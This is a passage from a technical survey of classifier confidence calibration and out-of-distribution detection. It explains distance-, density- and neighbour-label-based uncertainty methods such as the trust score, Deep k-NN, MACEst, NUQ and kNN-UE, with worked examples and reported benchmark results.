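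No method can remove this difficulty without assumptions about the data. In *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) consider intervals that should contain an unknown number, such as the change in a patient's blood pressure. A method can guarantee 95% coverage on average for any distribution of patients, as long as the new patient comes from the same distribution as the data. But coverage could be 0% for patients under 25 if higher coverage for older patients made up for it.

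Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved earlier that guaranteeing 95% coverage for every individual patient requires intervals of infinite average length, unless exact patient profiles recur. This is because outcomes could change abruptly at any one patient's exact profile, unless they are assumed to vary smoothly. Barber and colleagues show that weakening the guarantee to 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population hardly helps. The intervals must still be about as wide as those for 99.5% coverage across the whole population. They get more useful results by limiting the guarantee to certain groups, such as patients within some distance of a given point.

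A similar limit applies to the probabilities in classification. Suppose the true probability of a positive label is 0.5 for every input. Barber (2020), in *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, proves a bound under which a 90% interval for this probability must have an average length of at least 0.9 if it is to be valid for every distribution, regardless of the number of examples. Because inputs never repeat, the data could equally have come from a fine mixture of inputs that are certainly positive and inputs that are certainly negative, and the interval has to be valid in that case too.

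This limit is weaker when inputs repeat. According to *Distribution-free inference for regression* (2021), the intervals may shrink if the number of distinct possible inputs is much smaller than the square of the number of examples. Photographs don't meet this condition with 10,000 examples, because the square is 100 million and there are far more possible photographs than that. Other methods add assumptions. *Conditional predictive inference with Lᵏ-coverage control* (2025) describes a method by Zhang and Candès that gives approximate guarantees for individual points if the errors follow a mixture distribution.

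Neighbourhood methods also assume that accuracy changes gradually between nearby inputs. A few labels around an input are not enough to confirm that it does so there.

### Inputs of no known class

The local measures assume that every input belongs to one of the known classes. Xiong and colleagues limit their study to such inputs and leave others to future work. When the digit network is given a photograph of a shoe, the correct confidence is 0, but the largest of its three softmax probabilities is always at least 1/3. The full list of probabilities is also wrong, because it adds up to 1 while the true probability of each digit is 0. A calibrated answer requires either an extra class for "none of these" or a separate estimate of the probability that the prediction is correct.

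Researchers usually use the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, to test how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. When confidence is the score, the AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen familiar input has higher confidence than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

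The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. If every digit gets a confidence of 0.9 and every shoe gets 0.8, the AUROC is 1, although the confidence for the shoes should be 0. If every input in an even mix of shoes and ambiguous strokes gets a confidence of 0.25, the scores are perfectly calibrated, but the AUROC is 0.5. Detecting unfamiliar inputs also does not reveal which familiar inputs the network has misclassified.

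Converting a detection score into a calibrated confidence requires knowing how common unfamiliar inputs are. Suppose a distance score exceeds a threshold for 1% of digits and 50% of shoes, and the network correctly labels 90% of the digits above the threshold. If 1% of all inputs are shoes, about 34% of the inputs above the threshold are shoes, and their calibrated confidence as a group is 0.60. If half of all inputs are shoes, about 98% of the inputs above the threshold are shoes, and the calibrated confidence is 0.02. The AUROC is the same in both cases because it always compares one familiar input with one unfamiliar input.

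## Measuring how close an input is to the training data

A distance-based method compares an input's representation with those of reference examples, usually the training set, and reduces the comparison to one number. Proximity, which Xiong and colleagues used to define proximity bias, is one such measure. These measures differ mainly in their assumptions about how the reference examples are arranged.

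### Neighbours, class means and densities

Write z for the representation of the input. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, sort the reference examples by their distance from z and use the distance to the k-th closest, z₍ₖ₎:

k-th neighbour distance = ‖z − z₍ₖ₎‖

*Far Away in the Deep Space* (2022) uses the average of the k smallest distances instead, and calculates it separately for each part of an image:

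mean neighbour distance = (1/k) × Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ ‖z − z₍ᵢ₎‖

Sun and colleagues compared the two versions and found that they detected unfamiliar images about equally well.

The Mahalanobis distance, which Lee and colleagues applied to this problem in 2018, replaces the individual examples with a summary. It uses the mean μ of each class c and one covariance matrix Σ, shared by all classes, which describes how far examples spread around their class mean in each direction:

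squared Mahalanobis distance = min over c of (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)

The Mahalanobis distance gives less weight to a step in a direction where each class varies widely than to an equal step in a direction where it varies little. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) explains that the formula assumes the classes are Gaussian clouds with the same shape.

Kernel density estimation places a small bump on each of the n reference examples and averages their heights at z. With Gaussian bumps of width h in m dimensions,

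density at z = (1/n) × Σᵢ exp(−‖z − zᵢ‖² / 2h²) / (2πh²)^(m/2)

A normalising flow is a neural network f that learns a reversible transformation of the data into a simple distribution, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of an input x is then

log p(x) = log p_Gaussian(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

where the last term corrects for how much f stretches or compresses the space around x.

These measures can disagree even in two dimensions. Suppose a class has four reference examples, at (−2, 1), (−2, −1), (2, 1) and (2, −1). Their mean is (0, 0), their variance is 4 horizontally and 1 vertically, and their covariance is zero. Input A lies at (0, 0), in the gap between the left and right pairs, and input B lies at (2, 0), between the two examples on the right.

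| Measure | Input A | Input B | Closer to the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the 2nd neighbour | 2.24 | 1.00 | B |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | 0 | 1 | A |
| Kernel density, h = 1 | 0.013 | 0.048 | B |
| Kernel density, h = 3 | 0.0134 | 0.0118 | A |

A is perfectly typical by the Mahalanobis distance, although no example lies near it. Kernel density gives the same answer as the neighbour distance when the bumps are narrow and the same answer as the Mahalanobis distance when they are wide. Four examples are too few to show which answer is right. A is the less typical input if the class consists of two separate clumps, but it is the most typical input possible if the class is a single Gaussian cloud.

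Real representations often violate the Gaussian assumption. Sun and colleagues tested the representations of each class for normality and rejected it at the 5% level. They also compared detectors on ImageNet, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images and measuring the share of unfamiliar images accepted. With a ResNet-50 trained by a contrastive loss, which pulls images of the same class together, a detector based on neighbour distance accepted 38% of unfamiliar images, and a Mahalanobis detector accepted 63%.

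The Mahalanobis distance did better on average in a larger, newer comparison, in which Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet models on five sets of unfamiliar images. The neighbour distance wrongly accepted an average of 48.9% of these images, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance 42.5%, and their own version of the Mahalanobis distance, which first scales every representation to length 1, 34.9%. But the ranking depends on the network. On a contrastively trained ResNet-50, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted 95.5%, the neighbour distance 47.0% and the scaled version 44.5%.

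### Where to measure the distance

Because images with the same content can have very different pixels, most methods measure distance in a learned representation, often from the penultimate layer. Sun and colleagues found that this layer worked better than the smaller output layer used in contrastive training, probably because it preserves more information.

Distances measured at other layers can help too. In *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios*, Tomani, Waseda and colleagues (2023) measured neighbour distances at several layers and fitted a weight to each when calibrating the classifier. A few layers got most of the weight, and the logits were never among them. Including every layer did not necessarily improve calibration, and they attribute this to overfitting.

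The size of a network's internal representations limits how many layers a method can use. In *Multi-Layer Confidence Scoring for Detection of Out-of-Distribution Samples*, Capelli, de Souza Rosa and colleagues (2025) note that one layer's raw output can exceed a million numbers. They compress each layer's representation, group the compressed vectors into clusters, and compare an input's pattern of clusters across layers with the typical pattern for the predicted class.

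The length of a representation can distort distances. Two vectors at an angle of 30° are 5.2 apart if both have length 10, but 0.52 apart if both have length 1. In the network that Sun and colleagues examined, familiar images had longer representations than unfamiliar ones, so they could be farther from their neighbours. When every vector was scaled to length 1, the share of unfamiliar images accepted as familiar fell by 61 percentage points.

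Müller and Hein found the same effect in the Mahalanobis distance, which was small for images with short representations, so these images counted as familiar regardless of their content. Plain black or single-colour images often produce short representations. With one vision transformer, the ordinary Mahalanobis distance accepted at least 10% of the images in 14 of 17 tests on noise and other simple synthetic images. The scaled version did so in none. Scaling did not help three of the 44 models, and in two of these the lengths already roughly fit the Gaussian assumption.

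### How many neighbours

With k = 1, a single stray or mislabelled reference example can make a strange input look familiar. If k is larger than the number of examples in a class, the k-th neighbour must come from another class, so even a typical input looks far away. Sun and colleagues tried values from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. When they kept only 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best k fell to 10, which is the same fraction of the reference set as before. Tomani and colleagues found that their calibration method helped at every k they tried between 1 and 200, though it worked best at the values Sun and colleagues recommended.

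The k-th neighbour distance r also gives an estimate of density. A ball of radius r around the input contains k of the n reference examples, so the density is roughly k/n divided by the ball's volume. For vectors of length 1 in m dimensions, the volume grows roughly as r to the power m − 1. Ranking inputs by distance therefore ranks them by estimated density. But the density values are extremely sensitive to small changes in distance. With 2,048 dimensions, as in a ResNet-50, a 1% increase in distance reduces the estimate by a factor of about 700 million.

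### From a distance to a percentile

A neighbour distance of 0.62 means little on its own, because typical distances vary from network to network. A percentile compares it with the distances of familiar inputs:

percentile of distance t = 100 × (held-out inputs with distance ≤ t) / (all held-out inputs)

If a new input has a distance of 0.62, and 970 of 1,000 held-out inputs have a distance of 0.62 or less, the new input is at the 97th percentile. *Unified uncertainty calibration* (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz, 2023) describes the common practice of rejecting inputs beyond the 95th percentile, which also rejects 5% of familiar inputs.

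The comparison inputs should be new to the network. Training pulls the training examples towards others of their class, so their distances to one another tend to be smaller than those of equally ordinary new inputs. A training example is also its own nearest neighbour, at distance 0, unless the search excludes it. If 5% of the training examples but 12% of new familiar inputs have a distance above 0.50, a threshold of 0.50 would reject 12% of new familiar inputs instead of the intended 5%. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) sets its threshold from the distances within the reference set, so it avoids this problem only if the network has not trained on that set.

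The reference set can still be the training set, as long as the percentiles come from held-out inputs. CANARY, a detector that Shin and Kim (2026) present in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, searches only among correctly classified training images of the predicted class. It then converts the distance into a percentile using correctly classified validation images.

A percentile ranks an input's distance against those of held-out inputs. It is not the probability that the input is unfamiliar or that the prediction is wrong. It also carries little information about extreme inputs. With 1,000 held-out inputs, only ten distances determine everything above the 99th percentile, and any input farther away than all the held-out inputs is at the 100th, however much farther it is.

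### Memory and search time

A neighbour search has to store the reference vectors. ImageNet has about 1.28 million training images, and a ResNet-50 represents each with 2,048 numbers, so storing the vectors at four bytes per number takes about 10.5 gigabytes. The Mahalanobis distance needs only 1,000 class means and one covariance matrix, which take up about 25 megabytes.

An exact search compares the input with every stored vector, which takes about 2.6 billion multiplications in this example. This raised the time per image from about 7 milliseconds to about 10 on Sun and colleagues' hardware. When they kept only a random 1% of the training images, the extra time was negligible, and the share of unfamiliar images accepted rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%.

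CANARY also reduces memory and computation, by searching one class instead of a thousand and removing the 512 directions in which the representations vary most. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, its reference set takes about 0.6 gigabytes, and the method adds about 50 microseconds per query.

Approximate search avoids most of the comparisons. Hierarchical navigable small world search (HNSW) links each stored vector to some of its near neighbours and arranges the links in layers, with only a few widely spaced vectors in the top layer. The search starts there and repeatedly moves to the linked vector closest to the input. When no link leads closer, it continues from the same vector in the layer below. The number of comparisons typically grows with the logarithm of the number of vectors, so a set ten times larger adds only a modest amount of work. But the links take extra memory, and the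 search can miss a true neighbour. A miss can only increase the measured distance to the k-th neighbour, which makes familiar inputs seem farther from the training data than they are. If the held-out inputs go through the same search, the percentiles include this error too.

### High density for foreign images

A model of the density of training images can give foreign images a higher density than images like those it was trained on, contrary to what one would expect. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* They trained Glow, a normalising flow, on CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles, and measured density in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a higher density. CIFAR-10 test images averaged 3.46 and photographs of house numbers averaged 2.39. Each image consists of 3,072 numbers, so the gap adds up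 to about 3,300 bits, and a typical house number had about 2³³⁰⁰ times the density of a typical CIFAR-10 image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a flow trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density.

Nalisnick and colleagues trace the effect partly to the variances of the two data sets. A Gaussian example shows how low variance can produce high density. In 3,072 dimensions, a standard Gaussian is densest at its centre, but nearly all samples from it lie about 55 units away. An input at the centre would therefore have the highest density but be unlike the samples.

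A better density model would not necessarily solve the problem. *Perfect density models cannot guarantee anomaly detection* (2020) shows that density depends on how the data are expressed. If x is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the values 0.1 and 1 have the same density. If the data are recorded as x² instead, the same two cases have densities of 5 and 0.5, although nothing about them has changed.

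Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, give an example where the true density of familiar inputs is not the best detector of unfamiliar ones. Familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and unfamiliar inputs a Gaussian with mean 2, both with variance 1. Ranking inputs by their density under the familiar distribution treats −2 and 2 as equally strange, and separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.86. Treating larger values as stranger gives 0.92, but requires knowing where the unfamiliar inputs lie. Sun and colleagues prove that a threshold on neighbour distance matches the best possible decision given the estimated densities, assuming that unfamiliar inputs are equally likely everywhere outside the dense region.

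### Strange inputs with ordinary representations

A classifier can discard information that does not help it distinguish the classes it was trained on. Li and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on images of airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on images of dogs. The dogs' representations largely overlapped with the cats', and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of only 0.537. Researchers call the extreme form of this problem feature collapse, and some use training methods designed to prevent it.

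Larger networks preserve more of the information that distinguishes unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, but not all of it. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier to separate the representations of ImageNet images from those of similar images in unfamiliar classes. Even with representations from a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC was below 95%. They call the remaining error irreducible, but a non-linear classifier might reduce it.

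Representations also contain differences that are irrelevant to detecting unfamiliar inputs. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions that worked best for a given set of unfamiliar images, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one set made detection worse on others, so developers cannot choose the best directions without knowing which unfamiliar inputs to expect.

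### Familiar inputs with wrong answers, and distant ones with right answers

Sometimes the correct labels change while the inputs stay the same. Suppose a bank trains a classifier to flag transactions that break its rules, and then changes the rules. A transaction that was allowed last year now deserves a flag, but its distance to the training data hasn't changed. No measure based only on the inputs can detect this kind of change, however good the representation.

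Even when the labels have not changed, a prediction can also be wrong because the input looks typical of another class. Shin and Kim state that CANARY cannot detect such errors because the input lies where correctly classified examples of that class would lie.

A model can also be correct on inputs far from its training data. A program trained to pick the larger of two numbers below 100 may still be right about numbers in the millions. Shin and Kim tested whether distance separates the unusual images that classifiers get right from the ones they get wrong. They used 77 sets of corrupted, artistic or otherwise difficult images, all belonging to ImageNet classes. For a vision transformer, ordinary neighbour distance ranked correct predictions above errors with an average AUROC of 0.494, no better than chance, while softmax confidence reached 0.854. For another network, EfficientNet-B4, the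 values were 0.684 and 0.832.

Combining distance with softmax confidence in CANARY raised the AUROC only from 0.854 to 0.855 for the transformer, and from 0.832 to 0.841 for EfficientNet-B4. Distance helped most where softmax confidence ranked errors less well. AUROC does not measure calibration, so distance could still help correct the overall level of confidence under shift, even when it barely improves the ranking.

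### Is low density the same as ignorance?

Many papers treat low density as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz justify this by splitting the probability of an example into two factors:

p(x, y) = p(y | x) × p(x)

They relate aleatoric uncertainty to the probability of the label given the input, and epistemic uncertainty to the density of the input. Uncertainty about an unfamiliar input fits the definition of epistemic uncertainty because collecting more examples like that input would reduce it. Tomani and colleagues similarly argue for lowering confidence in sparse regions because the network has seen few or no examples there and so cannot predict reliably.

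Li and colleagues object that epistemic uncertainty, in the Bayesian sense, is uncertainty about which model is correct. This uncertainty disappears with unlimited familiar data, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They fitted a Bayesian final layer to images of airplanes, dogs and trucks. As the training data increased, uncertainty about the layer's parameters fell and the layer became worse at detecting unfamiliar images, until its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

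This result depends partly on the choice of model. If a relationship is known to be a straight line, two exact measurements determine it everywhere, even far from both. A linear final layer is similarly rigid, so enough familiar examples also determine its answers for unfamiliar inputs. The Bayesian calculation does not account for the possibility that the linear form fails for those inputs. A more flexible model could remain uncertain far from the data, so its uncertainty would follow density more closely. Low density therefore implies ignorance only to the extent that the known examples leave the answer in that region undetermined.

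A construction by Young supports one part of the density view and undermines another. A simplified version has two boxes of coins. The coins in the first box are fair. Those in the second all land the same way, but nobody knows which. A million tosses from the first box give no information about the second, while one toss from the second shows how all its coins land. The ignorance is exactly where the data are missing, as the density view predicts, but more data from the first box do not reduce it.

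Now suppose that one toss in 10,000 comes from the second box. The chance that none has come from it is 37% after 10,000 tosses and below 1% after 50,000. By then the ignorance has almost gone, although the density of second-box tosses is still one in 10,000. The ignorance here depends on the number of relevant examples, while density measures only their share.

A raw neighbour distance partly reflects this number, because with k fixed the distance shrinks as the reference set grows. Converting the distance into a percentile removes that information. Adding more data of the same kind shortens the distances of rare and common inputs alike, so a rare input stays near the 97th percentile even after the training set contains enough similar examples for the network to classify it reliably.

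## Confidence from the labels and errors of neighbours

The distance to an input's neighbours shows whether the training set contains similar examples, but not whether the classifier gets such examples right. The neighbours' labels give some evidence about that. If the digit network labels an image "1" but most of the similar stored images are 7s, the answer is doubtful however close they are. Several methods therefore combine distance with the neighbours' labels, or with the classifier's errors on them.

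### The trust score

Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *To Trust Or Not To Trust A Classifier*, compare an input's distance from the predicted class with its distance from the closest other class:

trust score = distance to the closest other class / distance to the predicted class

The distance to a class is the distance to its nearest stored example. Before measuring it, the method removes a fraction of each class's examples from the class's sparsest regions, so that a stray example cannot determine the distance.

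Suppose the digit network labels an image "1", and the nearest 1 is at distance 2, the nearest 7 at distance 3 and the nearest 9 at distance 6. The trust score is 3/2 = 1.5. If the network had labelled the same image "7", the score would be 2/3, or about 0.67. A score below 1 means that some other class is closer than the predicted one.

The trust score is not a probability. It has no upper limit, and the formula does not link a score of 1.5 to a particular rate of correct answers. The ratio also discards the scale of the distances. If the three distances were 20, 30 and 60, the score would still be 1.5, although the image would be ten times farther away. Random noise gets scores near 1 because it tends to be about equally far from every class, but the formula does not guarantee such scores for every unfamiliar input. Green and colleagues add that the score cannot account for aleatoric uncertainty.

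Jiang and colleagues prove that, given enough data and well-behaved classes, a high enough trust score means that the classifier agrees with the Bayes-optimal classifier, which always chooses the most probable class. A low enough score means that it disagrees. Agreement does not make an answer likely to be correct, since even the Bayes-optimal classifier is right only half the time on the blurred stroke.

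They tested the trust score on five small benchmark data sets with three kinds of classifier. They ranked the predictions by trust score and checked how often the classifier was right at the top of the ranking and wrong at the bottom. The trust score consistently did better than the classifier's own confidence, though its advantage shrank as the classifier became more accurate. On MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, the score offered little or no improvement, and they call the result on CIFAR-100 essentially negative. These tests measure only ranking, not how well calibrated a probability derived from the score would be.

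*Birds of a Feather Trust Together* (2022) describes a later method that keeps more of the information by combining the classifier's full list of probabilities with the input's similarity to several neighbours from every class.

### Neighbours at every layer

In *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, Papernot and McDaniel (2018) record the representation of each training image at every layer of the network. For a new input, they find the 75 training images with the most similar representations at each layer. The nonconformity of a candidate label is the number of these neighbours, summed over all layers, that have a different label.

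In a network with four layers, an input has 300 neighbours. If 240 of them are 1s, 45 are 7s and 15 are 9s, the nonconformity is 60 for "1", 255 for "7" and 285 for "9".

Whether a nonconformity of 60 is high depends on what is normal for familiar inputs. Papernot and McDaniel judge this with conformal prediction, which compares a new case with held-out labelled cases. They calculate the nonconformity of the true label for each of 750 held-out images. The p-value of a candidate label is the share of these images whose nonconformity is at least as high as the candidate's. If 90 of the 750 images have a nonconformity of at least 60, 3 have at least 255 and none has 285 or more, the p-values are 0.12 for "1", 0.004 for "7" and 0 for "9". The method predicts the label with the highest p-value, and that p-value is the credibility of the prediction.

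They also define "confidence" as 1 minus the second-highest p-value. In the example, confidence is 0.996 although credibility is only 0.12, because the neighbours nearly rule out the other labels but support "1" more weakly than usual. Low credibility is therefore the warning sign for an unfamiliar input.

Credibility is not the probability of a correct answer either. By construction, the true label of a familiar input gets a p-value below 0.1 at most about 10% of the time. On MNIST, the method misclassified 0.9% of the test images. If 10% of the test images had a credibility below 0.1, at least 91% of those low-credibility predictions would still be correct. On ordinary test images, softmax confidence matched accuracy more closely than credibility did. Papernot and McDaniel point out that softmax confidence was above 0.8 for almost all of these images, whereas credibility varied more with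 their difficulty.

On unfamiliar images, credibility was much lower than softmax confidence:

| Training set | Test images | Average softmax confidence | Average credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Letters (NotMNIST) | 0.33 | 0.06 |
| MNIST | Digits rotated by 45° | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| SVHN | Animals and vehicles (CIFAR-10) | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| SVHN | House numbers rotated by 45° | 0.33 | 0.18 |

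Low values are appropriate for the letters, animals and vehicles, where every answer is wrong. But the two averages are not directly comparable, because credibility also tends to be lower than softmax confidence on familiar images. An AUROC would show more directly which measure better separates familiar from unfamiliar images.

### The classifier's errors nearby

Green and colleagues designed MACEst to produce a calibrated probability using the classifier's errors on the neighbours. The method divides the labelled data into four parts, one each for training the classifier, searching for neighbours, fitting the method's coefficients and testing the result.

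For a new input, MACEst finds the k nearest examples in the search set, which the classifier has not trained on, and calculates two terms. If dᵢ is the distance to the i-th nearest neighbour, then

error term = Σ (1 if the classifier is wrong on neighbour i, otherwise 0) / dᵢ

distance term = Σ dᵢ / i

The error term represents aleatoric uncertainty, and the distance term represents epistemic uncertainty. Dividing each distance by its rank gives the nearest neighbours more weight. Green and colleagues found this weighting more robust when the neighbours fall into separate clusters.

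With three neighbours at distances 1, 2 and 3, the distance term is 1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3 = 3. At distances 10, 20 and 30, it is 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. If the classifier is wrong only on the second neighbour, the error term is 1/2 = 0.5 in the first case and 1/20 = 0.05 in the second. Far from the data, the neighbours' errors therefore have little effect compared with distance.

The paper's formula counts the neighbours that the classifier gets right, but the text describes counting those it gets wrong. The text must be correct, because with the formula as printed, getting more neighbours right would increase the uncertainty.

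The next step adds the two terms:

uncertainty score = α × error term + β × distance term

MACEst calculates such a score for each class, divides each score by the average over all classes, and applies a softmax to the negatives of the results. For example, scores of 3, 9 and 12 average 8, so they become 0.375, 1.125 and 1.5, and the probabilities are 0.56, 0.26 and 0.18. The confidence is the probability of the class that the original classifier predicted. Green and colleagues choose α and β to minimise the ECE of these confidences on the third part of the data.

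Because MACEst divides the scores by their average, scores of 30, 90 and 120 would give the same probabilities as 3, 9 and 12. Its confidence therefore falls when the scores of the different classes become similar, not merely because an input is far from the training data.

The description also seems to be incomplete. If no score is negative, these steps cannot give a confidence above about 0.25 with ten classes. MACEst's results on MNIST would be impossible under that limit, so the actual method probably includes another scaling step.

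The table gives the ECEs from Green and colleagues' comparison with the four rescaling methods on familiar data. Its last column shows the lowest ECE that any of the four achieved, which is a demanding standard.

| Data set | ECE of MACEst | Lowest ECE of the rescaling methods |
|---|---|---|
| EEG (brain recordings) | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| MNIST (digits) | 0.005 | 0.007 |
| Letters | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.019 | 0.011 |
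| Adult (census records) | 0.045 | 0.022 |
| 20 Newsgroups (text) | 0.051 | 0.029 |
| Text sentiment | 0.137 | 0.104 |

MACEst had the lowest ECE on only two of the seven datasets, and both leads were within the margin of error. Its clearest success was on MNIST, where its NLL was 0.07, compared with 0.115 to 0.13 for the rescaling methods. Green and colleagues attribute the weak results on text to their simple text representations, in which distance is a poor measure of similarity.

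MACEst did much better on unfamiliar data. In the test with growing noise, its average confidence followed accuracy down to about 10%, while the rescaled confidences levelled off much higher. On images of pure noise, it often gave a confidence of about 10% and almost never a high one.

MACEst's rank correlation with the trust score was 0.964 on ordinary digits and 0.841 on noise, while the rescaling methods had almost no correlation with it on noise. Green and colleagues take this as evidence that MACEst is trustworthy, but the argument is partly circular. MACEst and the trust score both compare an input's distances to the different classes, so their results would tend to agree even if those distances were misleading. The test with growing noise is better evidence because it compares confidence with accuracy.

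*DBCal* (Hagen, Pazdernik and colleagues, 2022) also uses the classifier's record on similar cases, but measures similarity between the network's outputs. It divides the density of correct predictions around an output by the density of all predictions there. If each density adds up to 1, the ratio must also be multiplied by the overall accuracy, which the printed formula omits. For a classifier that is right 80% of the time everywhere, the two densities are identical, so their ratio is 1 instead of 0.8. The ECE was below 0.002 on a simple two-class problem and just over 0.02 on microscope images of a ceramic. Like rescaling, the method cannot distinguish the blurred stroke from the shoe.

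### Both kinds of uncertainty from one estimate

MACEst's two terms are rules of thumb. Kotelevskii, Artemenkov and colleagues (2022), in *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network*, derive similar quantities from a statistical estimate. Their method, NUQ, begins with a weighted vote among the neighbours. For two classes, the estimated probability of class 1 is

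q = total weight of neighbours labelled 1 / total weight of all neighbours

where a neighbour's weight shrinks with its distance from the input.

The probability of a wrong prediction at the input has two parts. Even the Bayes-optimal classifier errs with a probability equal to the smaller of the two true class probabilities, and this is the aleatoric part. The epistemic part is the extra risk that arises because q is only an estimate. A standard inequality limits this extra risk to twice the error in q. With enough data, that error roughly follows a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance

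τ² = C × q(1 − q) / (N × density)

where N is the number of stored examples and C is a constant that depends on how the weights shrink. The average size of such an error is √(2/π) × τ, or about 0.8τ, so

total uncertainty = min(q, 1 − q) + 1.6τ

The quantity N × density / C acts as an effective number of neighbours. If q is 0.7 and there are 100 effective neighbours, τ is 0.046, the aleatoric part is 0.30 and the epistemic part is 0.07, for a total of 0.37. With one effective neighbour, τ is 0.46 and the epistemic part rises to 0.73, which brings the total to 1.03, too high to be a probability. NUQ estimates an upper limit on the average risk, and the Gaussian approximation is poor with so few neighbours.

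The formula also ignores distance when all the neighbours have the same label. In that case q(1 − q) is 0, so both parts of the formula are 0, however far away the neighbours are. An image of a shoe whose nearest stored digits were all 1s would get an uncertainty of 0.

Kotelevskii and colleagues first tested how well the epistemic part separates CIFAR-100 images from three sets of unfamiliar images. The AUROC was between 0.897 and 0.968, almost the same as for Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which measures density with one Gaussian per class. This is expected, because NUQ used the same kind of density on CIFAR-100. With a kernel density, the AUROC on house numbers fell from 0.897 to 0.844.

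On ImageNet, the kernel density worked better. NUQ reached an AUROC of 0.824 on ImageNet-O, a set of images from unfamiliar classes, compared with 0.758 for the next best method. On ImageNet-R it reached 0.995, compared with 0.858. But the images in ImageNet-R belong to familiar classes, and a classifier can label some of them correctly. The result therefore shows that NUQ detects the change in style, but it doesn't show that NUQ's uncertainty matches the classifier's accuracy.

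NUQ also performed well when labelled data were scarce. Kotelevskii and colleagues trained a language model on small fractions of several text data sets and used each method to decide which predictions to withhold. When the model was trained to judge whether sentences are grammatical using 1% of the training data, the Gaussian method did substantially worse than the softmax, while NUQ did at least as well as the softmax. They attribute the difference to the Gaussian assumption, which fits poorly when a class has few examples.

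### What labels add to distance

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, tested their method with and without the neighbours' labels. The method, kNN-UE, multiplies all the logits by one number W, which depends on the input:

W = (α/K) × Σ exp(−dₖ / s) + λ × (S/K + b)

The first term is large when the K neighbours are close. In the second term, S is the number of neighbours whose label matches the predicted class. The developers fit α, s, λ and b on validation data. Multiplying the logits by W is the same as dividing them by a temperature of 1/W.

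Suppose α and λ are 0.5, s is 1 and b is 0.1, and the three neighbours are at distances 0.5, 1 and 1.5. The distance term is then 0.20. If all three labels match the prediction, the label term is 0.55 and W is 0.75. For logits of 4, 3 and 1, this lowers the confidence from 0.71 to 0.63. If only one label matches, W is 0.42 and the confidence is 0.51.

Because the two terms are added, matching labels can make up for distance. If the neighbours are so far away that the distance term is 0, but all their labels match, W is still 0.55 and the confidence is 0.57. This confidence is higher than for the nearby input with only one matching label.

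Hashimoto and colleagues trained language models on three tasks: deciding whether a review is positive, deciding how two sentences are logically related, and finding names of people, organisations and places. They used 32 neighbours from the training set and tested each model on text like its training data and on text from other sources. The table gives the average ECE over five runs.

| Test data | Softmax | Temperature scaling | kNN-UE, distance only | kNN-UE, distance and labels |
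|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (familiar) | 0.0442 | 0.0410 | 0.0133 | 0.0095 |
| Restaurant reviews | 0.0469 | 0.0510 | 0.0223 | 0.0145 |
| Sentence pairs, MNLI (familiar) | 0.0836 | 0.0273 | 0.0128 | 0.0141 |
| Sentence pairs, SNLI | 0.0977 | 0.0392 | 0.0212 | 0.0180 |
| Names in broadcast news (familiar) | 0.0779 | 0.0534 | 0.0337 | 0.0178 |
| Names in newspaper text | 0.1705 | 0.1276 | 0.0878 | 0.0750 |
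| Names in telephone conversations | 0.2120 | 0.1969 | 0.1461 | 0.1415 |

Distance alone accounts for most of the improvement over temperature scaling. Adding the labels reduced ECE further on six of the seven sets, most clearly for names in broadcast news, where it fell by almost half. ECE rose slightly on MNLI, but by less than the variation between runs. Removing the label term also removes the constant b, so some of the gain could come from the extra flexibility that b adds rather than from the labels.

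The labels mainly reduced confidence in wrong predictions. On restaurant reviews, average confidence fell from 0.82 to 0.72 for wrong predictions and from 0.95 to 0.93 for correct ones.

The neighbour search added less than a tenth to the running time on sentence pairs. It doubled the time needed to find names, because that task requires a search for every word.

### Wrong labels and rare classes

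A wrong label in the stored data can mislead all of these methods. The trust score is especially vulnerable, because a single example can determine the distance to a whole class. Suppose the network labels an image "1", and the image lies at distance 1 from the nearest stored 1 and at distance 5 from the nearest stored 7. Its trust score is 5. If another stored 1, mislabelled as a 7, lies at distance 0.5, the score drops to 0.5. Removing examples in sparse regions of each class helps, because the mislabelled 1 is probably far from the real 7s. But Jiang and colleagues skipped that step on the larger image sets to save time.

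MACEst is also sensitive to nearby mistakes, because it divides each neighbour's error by its distance. A correct prediction on a mislabelled neighbour counts as an error, and at a distance of 0.01 it adds 100 to the error term.

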